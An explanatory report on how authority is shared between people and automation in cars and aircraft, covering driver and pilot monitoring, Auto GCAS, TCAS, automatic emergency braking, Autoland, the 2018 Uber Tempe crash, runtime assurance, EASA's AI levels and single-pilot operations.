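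The design of a driver-assistance system may influence drivers more than reminders do. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did more tasks unrelated to driving with a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same carmaker. In another survey, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the carmaker, though all of those systems required supervision. A carmaker whose marketing and smooth steering suggest that the car needs no help is relying on the camera to correct that impression.

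### Predicting readiness from several signals

If gaze is not enough, a car could also measure signals from the driver's body. In a 2026 simulator experiment, Azimi and colleagues recorded three such signals, along with how people drove. They measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and variation in the time between heartbeats. Both reflect stress and effort. They also shone near-infrared light through the forehead to estimate blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which changes with mental work.

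The bodily signals did not vary consistently with the secondary tasks, although such signals can change while outward behaviour stays the same and so might reveal a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The type of hazard mattered more to the takeovers. Even a perfect measure of the driver's state would therefore not be enough to judge readiness, because the same driver may be ready for a wreck visible from far away but not for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

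Some of the signals are also slow. Blood oxygen in the brain lags mental activity by several seconds, and skin conductance takes a second or more to respond. These signals may help track fatigue over an hour, but they cannot show whether the driver has noticed the brake lights ahead. Steering and pedal movements are fast and easy to measure, but they are informative only once the driver has taken over.

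It is also hard to tell from an average difference between groups how often a monitor would misjudge one person. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 drivers are not ready, and that a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the ready drivers and 90% of the unready ones. It will flag 45 unready drivers and 95 ready ones, so about two out of three flags will be wrong. It will also miss the other 5 unready drivers. A developer would need to report real figures of this kind.

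Liang and colleagues propose adapting the lead time to each driver. This would be safe if the car only added time for drivers who seem unready. If it also shortened the lead time for drivers who seem ready, the 5 missed drivers would get less time, though they need it most.

### Detecting drunk, drowsy and unconscious drivers

A camera can recognise sleep and unresponsiveness more easily than readiness. Euro NCAP counts an eye closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep. It counts a driver as unresponsive if the eyes stay closed for 6 seconds, or if the driver doesn't look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning. Closed eyes indicate sleep much more reliably than open eyes indicate attention. However, the image from San Antonio appears to show one of the driver's eyes closed and the other partly open, while the gaze data show him glancing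 back and forth.

Drowsiness is harder to detect because it has no clear threshold. Euro NCAP defines it using a scale on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9, and requires the system to detect it before the driver passes a certain level. Developers therefore train and test their systems against tired people's self-ratings, which are an uncertain standard.

Euro NCAP gives a few points to any system that can detect impairment from alcohol or drugs, without specifying in detail how the car should warn the driver. It also lets the system take up to 10 minutes of driving at 50 km/h or more to learn how a person drives. The Philadelphia driver told police that she had joined the motorway about 3.4 miles before the crash, a distance she would have covered in less than three minutes at her speed. A system that needed the full 10 minutes might still have been learning when she hit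 the Elantra. The NTSB wants all new cars to detect alcohol and to prevent or limit driving, and Congress has told NHTSA to write a rule on impaired driving, but NHTSA has missed the deadline.

### Watching pilots

Gaze is an even weaker sign of readiness in a pilot than in a driver. A driver should mostly look ahead, so a carmaker can treat the windshield as the right place to look and everywhere else as wrong. A pilot flying on instruments should keep looking from one display to another, and the right display depends on what the aircraft is doing. An eye tracker could usefully detect that neither pilot had looked at the flight mode annunciator after the automation changed mode, but not whether a pilot who did look had understood the change. Most of the surprised pilots in the earlier experiments lacked that understanding.

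In an airliner, each pilot already monitors the other for incapacitation. This works well unless both are incapacitated at once. In January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air Airbus A320 in Indonesia were asleep at the same time for 28 minutes, according to the country's accident investigators. The aircraft drifted off course before one woke up and corrected it. A camera that sounded an alarm when both pilots had closed their eyes for several seconds would probably have woken them almost at once.

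Sudden illness is so rare that false alarms would be the main difficulty in detecting it. DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004) studied US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998 for the FAA and found 0.058 medical events per 100,000 flight hours, or about one every 1.7 million hours. A monitor that detected every event but gave one false alarm per 1,000 hours would produce about 1,700 false alarms for each real one. A crew could dismiss most of them in a second by pressing a button, so the monitor might still be worth using to prompt the crew, but it would be unacceptable for the aircraft to take control from a healthy pilot because of a false alarm.

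Fatigue is much more common, so a larger share of alerts would be true, but it is hard to measure in a cockpit. Pilots wear sunglasses in strong light and sometimes oxygen masks, which hide parts of the face. Some countries also allow one pilot to take a planned nap in the seat while the other flies, so the monitor would need to account for which pilot is supposed to be awake. Pilots may also resist being recorded if they think their employer could use the recordings to discipline them. An alarm that stores no images would avoid most of that objection, but investigators would lose the kind of picture that revealed so much about the Philadelphia crash.

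## When should the machine act without waiting for a person?

The clearest reason to let a machine act by itself is lack of time. If there is less time than most people need to respond, a warning cannot be the safeguard. A warning also fails, however early, if the only person who could respond is unconscious.

Lack of time doesn't settle the matter, because the machine may be wrong about the hazard. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *L* the harm that acting would prevent, *c* the harm done by acting for nothing, and *r* the probability that a warned person would deal with a real hazard in time. If people can dismiss a false warning harmlessly, acting is better than warning when

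$$p\,(1-r)\,L > (1-p)\,c$$

The slower people are compared with the time available, the less evidence a machine should need before it acts. Suppose a needless intervention does a hundredth as much harm as the accident. If nobody could respond in time, the machine should act once the hazard is about 1% likely. If 90% of people would respond in time, it should wait until the hazard is about 9% likely, and if 99% would, it should wait until the hazard is 50% likely. These numbers are invented, and designers can rarely measure either harm well.

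### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The system combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity to predict a collision (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If one is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull it up. The recovery starts "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin.

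An automatic recovery system can act later than a warning because it doesn't have to allow time for the pilot to respond. In a hypothetical dive at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, a fighter loses 125 metres of height each second. Rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds and uses about 190 metres, and pulling up at 5 g uses about 210 more. An automatic recovery can therefore start 400 metres above the ground, about 3 seconds before impact. A warning that allowed the pilot 4 seconds to respond would have to sound at 900 metres. Many pilots at that height would be diving on purpose and about to pull up, so most of the warnings would be false. By the time the automatic system acts, a pilot who was going to recover would normally have done so.

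Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements, in order of priority, as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The first means that the system must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. The second means that it must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that put it first would pull up whenever the danger was uncertain, and pilots would switch it off before the missions on which they most needed it. Pilots can override an automatic recovery.

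AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the total may have risen. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. This count of saves is more convincing than most counts of avoided accidents, which are often doubtful because the person might have recovered unaided. The system acts so late that few pilots could still have saved themselves. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports a fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot was unconscious and could not have responded to any warning.

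Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, while the Air Force was still installing the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one pilot had become disoriented during an intercept mission and the other on a landing approach. The Air Force began adding the system to the F-35 in 2019. The F-35 programme office forecasts that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of that fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

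Avoiding the ground is unusually well suited to automatic action because the ground stays where the map shows it and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Collisions between two aircraft are harder to prevent because either one may manoeuvre unexpectedly.

### What TCAS expects of pilots

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners leaves the pilots to fly the avoidance maneuver. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates the time until each comes closest. It first issues a traffic advisory so that the pilots can prepare. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that their instructions do not conflict.

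The FAA's booklet on TCAS, available on SKYbrary, lists warning times that vary with altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, a traffic advisory comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach and a resolution advisory about 35 seconds before. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet, the times are 25 and 15 seconds. Longer warning times would protect a larger volume of air but cause more unnecessary alerts.

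TCAS assumes that pilots start to respond to the first resolution advisory within 5 seconds and accelerate at 0.25 g until they are climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS then strengthens or reverses the command, it assumes that they respond within 2.5 seconds and manoeuvre harder.

These assumptions affect how far apart the aircraft pass. Suppose two aircraft are level at 7,000 feet and one receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before they would meet. If its pilot responds after 5 seconds, the aircraft climbs about 460 feet by the closest approach. Each further second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so if the pilot takes 10 seconds, the aircraft climbs only about 335 feet, slightly less than the 350 feet of separation that TCAS aims for at that height.

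### What pilots do

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how pilots responded to TCAS resolution advisories. Their stricter method compared each aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the speed the advisory required. An aircraft that has to change from climbing to descending may not reach that speed in time even if its pilot does everything right, so they also used a method that allowed for a 5-second reaction and limited acceleration.

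| Response after 8 seconds, by the more lenient method | Share of advisories |
|---|---:|
| Followed | 55% |
| Too weak | 31% |
| None | 9% |
| In the opposite direction | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% |

Airline pilots did slightly better, following 59%. Pilots followed 63% of commands to level off, but only 30% of commands to climb and 34% of commands to descend, which are the most demanding. Of 38 aircraft flying level when told to climb or descend, 2 followed the command and 24 did not respond. The radar updated only about every 4 seconds, so some of these classifications may be wrong, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

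In close encounters, the aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically when pilots followed a climb or descend advisory, compared with about 280 feet when they did not respond. Pilots followed the advisory in only seven of these encounters, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, give reasons why noncompliance may be less dangerous than it looks. They cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of resolution advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. US pilots may also disregard an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

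Pilots may have learned that many advisories are unnecessary, much as drivers learn to ignore false collision warnings. But Londner and Moss built a model of pilot response from about 81,000 US encounters, used it to simulate dangerous ones, and found that standard models may underestimate the risk of collision. Those models assume the same chance of a response in every encounter, whereas pilots are less likely to respond in some of the encounters where a response is most needed. Their response depended partly on whether the advisory reversed what the aircraft was already doing.

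### Linking TCAS to the autopilot

Airbus lets the autopilot respond to alerts from the collision avoidance system, TCAS. When a traffic advisory sounds, the automation arms a TCAS mode, and if a resolution advisory follows, it flies to the required vertical speed. The pilots watch and can disconnect the autopilot at any time to fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that A350 and A380 crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories, in an analysis of more than 130,000 flights. This shows that crews accept the function, though Airbus does not say how well they flew the manoeuvre by hand in the other 9%.

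According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the automatic response may start up to 3, 4 or 5 seconds after the advisory, and a later start requires a harder manoeuvre. The slowest permitted response therefore matches the pilot response time TCAS is designed for. Much of the benefit of automation must come from making the right manoeuvre every time, rather than making it sooner. The same time limits apply when TCAS strengthens or reverses its command, although TCAS is then designed for a response within 2.5 seconds.

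SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study for Europe's air traffic research programme, simulated what would happen if every type of airliner could respond automatically to collision-avoidance advisories. Automatic responses made collisions less likely as long as they began within 4 seconds, whether half or all of the aircraft had the function. The study also tested starting the response after 2 seconds and delaying the first advisory by 3 seconds. The later advisories fitted better with air traffic control and were more acceptable to pilots. A dependable automatic response can therefore reduce unnecessary alerts, because the system can wait for better evidence before issuing one.

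Automating the response can help only aircraft that have the equipment. According to EUROCONTROL, only about a third of A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function switched on in September 2021, although Airbus says many others already had the necessary equipment.

Airlines and regulators also had to settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or an air traffic controller when the two conflict. In July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, received a TCAS command to climb while a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the crew of a cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two. Under today's rules, a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, and pilots must never manoeuvre against it.

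### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking usually comes after a warning, so the driver has a chance to act first. In a 2017 study of US crash rates, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found that cars with forward collision warning alone ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often than the same models without it. With both warning and automatic braking, the reduction was 50%. Drivers who buy these features may differ from those who don't, but the comparison suggests that many drivers still respond too late or too weakly after a warning.

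How long the car should wait before braking depends on its speed. A driver who steers around an obstacle needs about 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s², whatever the speed. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² has to begin about 1 second before the car would reach the obstacle at 30 mph, but 2.4 seconds before at 75 mph. At 30 mph, the car can therefore wait until the driver has almost no time left to swerve and still stop in time. At 75 mph, a car that waited until the driver could no longer swerve would hit the obstacle at about 59 mph. To avoid the crash, it would have to brake earlier, when an attentive driver might still be planning to change lanes.

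NHTSA's 2024 rule pushes carmakers towards earlier braking. As adopted, it requires new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph without any action by the driver. The main carmakers' association objected that cars would brake much sooner than their drivers, or the drivers behind them, expected.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland takes over an entire flight. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the aircraft.

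Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. The aircraft dated from 1984, and according to King Air Magazine a maintenance company had installed Autoland in February 2025. In a statement carried by ABC News in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control. The aircraft landed itself near Denver, and nobody was hurt.

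FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system activated itself and that the pilots, who were conscious throughout, chose to monitor it instead of disengaging it because conditions were complex. One landing shows that the system can handle a real emergency, but gives little evidence about how often it would activate needlessly or how it would cope with a damaged aircraft.

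The system has good reason to start a descent here without waiting for the pilot, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing. A pilot's assurance that all is well is therefore weak evidence. The pilot would have ample time to respond to an alert, since a person without extra oxygen can usually function for several minutes at 23,000 feet, where the pressure failed, but that response may not be sound.

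These systems share out authority quite differently:

| System | When the machine acts | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | At the last moment for a safe recovery | Override it |
| TCAS alone | Never; it only gives commands | Fly the manoeuvre, or fail to |
| TCAS linked to the autopilot | Within 3 to 5 seconds of a command | Disconnect and fly by hand |
| Automatic emergency braking | When a crash is close and the driver has not done enough | Usually override it by steering or accelerating |
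| Autoland | When someone presses the button, or the pilot seems incapacitated | Disengage it |

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while one operator supervised. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data and cameras to describe the last few seconds before the crash.

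| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| 6.0 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
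| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and begins a one-second hold on braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph |

The software discarded an object's previous positions every time it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating the pedestrian as a new object and never detected that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

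Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a crash would need braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than a set limit. Uber was worried that the software would detect hazards that weren't there and brake violently. During the hold, the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over. But drivers in takeover experiments usually need much more than one second even with an alert, and the car gave no alert when the hold began, so only an operator who had already seen the pedestrian could have used that second.

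If a collision was unavoidable when the hold ended, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. The operator had to handle the emergency. The NTSB found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Removing the hold alone would not have prevented the crash. When the hold began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43 mph. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph. The software lost more time during the four seconds when it had detected her but failed to predict her path.

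The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to prioritize commands to the brakes if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system may have done worse.

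The operator was a weak safeguard, and Uber had reason to know it. She had supervised the same route 73 times before. On this trip, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her account streamed a television show throughout. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one the previous autumn. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact.

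After the crash, Uber removed the hold, left Volvo's braking on and put a second operator back in the car. It worked with Volvo to change the radar frequencies and decide which system had priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25, and predictions don't need to reach as far ahead at lower speeds.

### Runtime assurance

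Uber turned off a simpler system that could have corrected the complex, unfinished one in charge of the car. Runtime assurance keeps a simpler system ready to take over. A complex controller runs the vehicle while a monitor checks whether the vehicle remains safe. If the vehicle gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller, which engineers have tested or proved more thoroughly. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

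With a monitor and a backup controller, engineers do not have to prove that the complex controller is safe. They can let a neural network fly the aircraft if they show that the monitor always switches to the backup in time and that the backup always recovers the aircraft. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with the pilot as the complex controller whose behavior engineers cannot verify.

The monitor must switch while the backup can still succeed. Waiting for the vehicle to enter a dangerous state would be too late, so the monitor repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup took over now. Let *d* be the smallest distance from the hazard along that predicted recovery, and *b* a safety buffer. The monitor switches when

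$$d \leq b$$

A larger buffer allows for errors in the sensors, the map and the prediction, but it also causes more needless interventions. In the invented dive above, suppose the error in the predicted clearance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres. With a 40-metre buffer, the aircraft would hit the ground during the recovery about 1 time in 44. With 60 metres it would do so about 1 time in 740, and with 95 metres about 1 time in a million. In this dive, the system would act less than half a second earlier with the 95-metre buffer than with the 40-metre one. But with the 95-metre buffer, a pilot deliberately flying 80 metres above the ground would trigger the system constantly. Better sensors would allow a smaller buffer without adding risk.

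The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the vehicle. A car can usually brake, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, which is also a problem for the Level 3 fallback manoeuvre. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup must be able to keep flying until a person or another system can land it. Engineers also have to decide when to hand control back to the complex controller. If it takes over as soon as the danger has passed, it may steer back towards the limit, and the two controllers can keep switching.

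A proof covers only the conditions the engineers assumed. If the monitor receives a false position, for example, it can classify an aircraft on course to crash as safe, or take control when there is no danger.

### The case against automatic authority

Bad sensor data can make a protective system dangerous, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Comparing data from several sensors does not always prevent this. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. One of its three air data units had sent brief false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers compared the three sources, but their method of filtering out errors failed when spikes came at a particular interval. The ATSB found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

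An intervention can also surprise the driver or pilot. Someone who does not know why the machine has acted may resist a correct manoeuvre or accept a wrong one, and in the fastest emergencies there is no time to explain. Complacency is also a risk, because a driver who relies on emergency braking is more exposed to hazards it cannot handle.

Responsibility is harder to settle when control is shared. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed the braking hold and chosen to rely on one person whose attention was likely to drift. If the law places most of the blame on the operator, companies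 have less reason to fix such designs.

These objections are mostly reasons to limit what the machine can do. A designer can restrict the size and duration of an intervention, give the system sensors that fail independently, and let the person override it. If MCAS had been limited to a single movement, the 737 MAX pilots would have faced a much smaller problem.

An override also has a drawback, because it lets a confused person cancel a correct action. It is most valuable when the person can see something the machine cannot detect and has time to act on it. A disoriented fighter pilot three seconds from the ground usually has neither the information nor the time, while the pilots of an airliner whose sensors disagree may have both.

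### How EASA divides authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out how pilots and other users should share authority with AI. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning defines three levels, each in two parts:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the person's perception or analysis | Full |
| 1B | Supports the person's decisions | Full |
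| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA classes AI systems as level 1 (assistance), level 2 (human-AI teaming) or level 3 (advanced automation). Its detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, as do the first rules on trustworthy AI that it proposed in November 2025. The proposed rules would therefore leave a person in a supervising role. TCAS and Auto GCAS use conventional logic rather than machine learning, so the guidance was not written for them.

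The levels sort systems by how much authority the person keeps, but they do not specify how much time the person needs to use it. At level 3A, the person steps in when the system raises an alert, much like a driver at SAE Level 3. A person with 30 seconds to respond may be able to use that authority, but a system that leaves only 3 seconds is in practice at level 3B, even if its designer classifies it as 3A. A manufacturer seeking approval for level 2B or 3A should therefore have to show through testing that ordinary pilots can understand the situation and override the machine in the time available.

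## How many vehicles can one person oversee, and can one pilot do the work of two?

When a vehicle can operate without help for a while, its operator has time for something else. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot of an airliner sleep while the other flies alone, and robotaxi companies already have one remote worker on duty for every few dozen cars. How few people a company needs depends largely on how long each vehicle can wait for help. A robotaxi can usually stop, but an airliner has to keep flying. Its autopilot can hold a steady course for hours but cannot deal with every fault.

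### One pilot flying, one asleep

On very long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can fly while the others rest. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a crew of two would take off and land together but take turns sleeping during the cruise, for about two to two and a half hours at a time. The pilot on duty would wake the other for any problem too difficult to handle alone. Single-pilot operation, with only one pilot on board, is a separate idea and is further off.

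Airbus and Dassault have argued for eMCO, the cruise-only version. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, the lone pilot would have to meet higher standards of experience and health. The change would ease a shortage of pilots, and the resting pilot could sleep in a proper rest area instead of dozing in the cockpit. Pilots already fly alone during a colleague's planned nap, which European guidance limits to 45 minutes, plus 20 minutes to recover. Under eMCO they would fly alone for much longer, with their colleague further away.

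EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, to find out whether flying with one pilot resting could be as safe as having two pilots at work throughout. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the other used an A350 simulator to examine normal flight and failures. The researchers then went through the events a crew might face, from a radio call to a fire, and worked out what would change if one pilot was resting.

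### What the second pilot does

When an airline pilot falls ill today, a second pilot is there to notice. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the second pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues concluded that no available sensor can match a co-pilot, who can also ask questions. On passenger flights, cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who became ill at a random moment would wait an average of seven and a half minutes for the next check, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

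A pilot's sudden collapse may not be the greatest obstacle. US airline pilots had about one medical event per 1.7 million flight hours in the FAA study described earlier. If regulators applied the limit they use for catastrophic equipment failures, one per billion hours, the autopilot and the woken colleague together would be allowed to fail to save the aircraft in about 1 in 600 of these events. That seems achievable in cruise with the autopilot on.

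Subtler impairment is far more common. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) write that surveyed pilots had noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 3,000 times the rate of medical events. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers probably include excessive tiredness, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Pilots who had seen a case may also have been more likely to respond. Sensors have the most difficulty recognising impairment when the pilot is still sitting upright and pressing buttons.

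Fatigue was the most common kind of impairment in the survey, and flying alone seems to make it worse. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the eMCO period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and those flying said they were bored throughout. For the resting pilot to sleep better, the other has to keep a long, quiet watch with nobody to talk to. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether pilots would be better rested overall.

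People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, so waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two. Earlier research found that the effect can last up to 35 minutes, and almost every aircraft emergency described so far would be over by then. The lone pilot must either handle the first half hour unaided or accept help from a groggy colleague. In the A350 experiment, most participants found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period. Several called it artificial and thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain who had just woken to stay out of an emergency.

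The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, as crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest. This is mildly encouraging, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again. The returning pilot had missed everything since the rest began, and the pilot flying had to brief them while dealing with the problem.

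A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave no time to brief the resting pilot. At 35,000 feet, a person without supplemental oxygen typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time, and Rutten and colleagues were unsure this was feasible.

A second pilot's cross-checking is harder to replace with equipment. In the A350 experiment, one pilot alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew caught the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check a predictable entry, such as a mistyped altitude, but it is much less able to assess a judgement that depends on the weather, the patient and the runway. Pilots who expected the medical problem to grow and woke their colleague early had a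 lower workload than those who waited, so training could recover part of the loss.

Toilet breaks are also a problem for a lone pilot. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and the experiments used eMCO periods of two and a half hours. A pilot who cannot wait would have to leave the cockpit or wake a colleague who is not yet fit to fly.

### What the study settled

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show eMCO to be as safe as normal two-pilot flying, but they did not show that it is too dangerous. They could not assess how well the systems supporting the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA also stresses that the study took current cockpits as its reference. A new design might be safer, but its manufacturer would have to prove it.

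Rutten and colleagues also expected no economic benefit from eMCO, assuming that limits on pilots' working hours stayed as they are. Airlines would probably save the cost of a relief pilot only if regulators also allowed two-pilot crews to work longer flights. That change would weaken the argument that eMCO is mainly a remedy for fatigue.

Pilot unions oppose any reduction in the number of pilots in the cockpit. Writing for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), Francis (2025) argues in *RCO Update* that two people checking each other and deciding together are the essential safeguard when something goes wrong. ALPA responds to the fatigue argument by saying that countries with tired pilots should improve their rest rules. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since unions protect jobs and manufacturers sell aircraft. The study supports the unions on cross-checking and incapacitation,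 but not their stronger position that no future cockpit could make eMCO acceptable.

In January 2025, Goytia reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) that EASA had moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030. EASA has since renamed the work "smart cockpits", and its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists it as on hold. EASA wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology with two pilots on duty first. This is a safe way to gather data, but the second pilot will be correcting errors throughout. Unless airlines record the errors that pilot catches, years of good results will not show that the technology could replace the second pilot.

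In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

Small aircraft provide some evidence about flying with one pilot for the whole flight. Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data from the 1980s, which include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. The charter aircraft had far less automation than a modern airliner and, unlike aircraft with Autoland, could not land themselves. Regulators accept single pilots in small aircraft partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

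Even there, the FAA has become stricter. In September 2026 it withdrew the exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Two groups representing business aviation and Citation pilots have questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

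### Advising a car or driving it

Remote workers can help a driverless car in two ways. A remote driver steers and brakes over a network link, while a remote adviser answers questions, such as whether the car may go around a lorry blocking the lane, and the car keeps driving itself.

A car that depends on a remote driver has no driver if the link fails, and even a working link adds a delay to the driver's ordinary reaction time. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. Video has to reach the worker and a command has to return, so the longer delay adds about half a second in total. In that time a car travels 6.7 metres at 30 mph, but less than half a metre at 2 mph.

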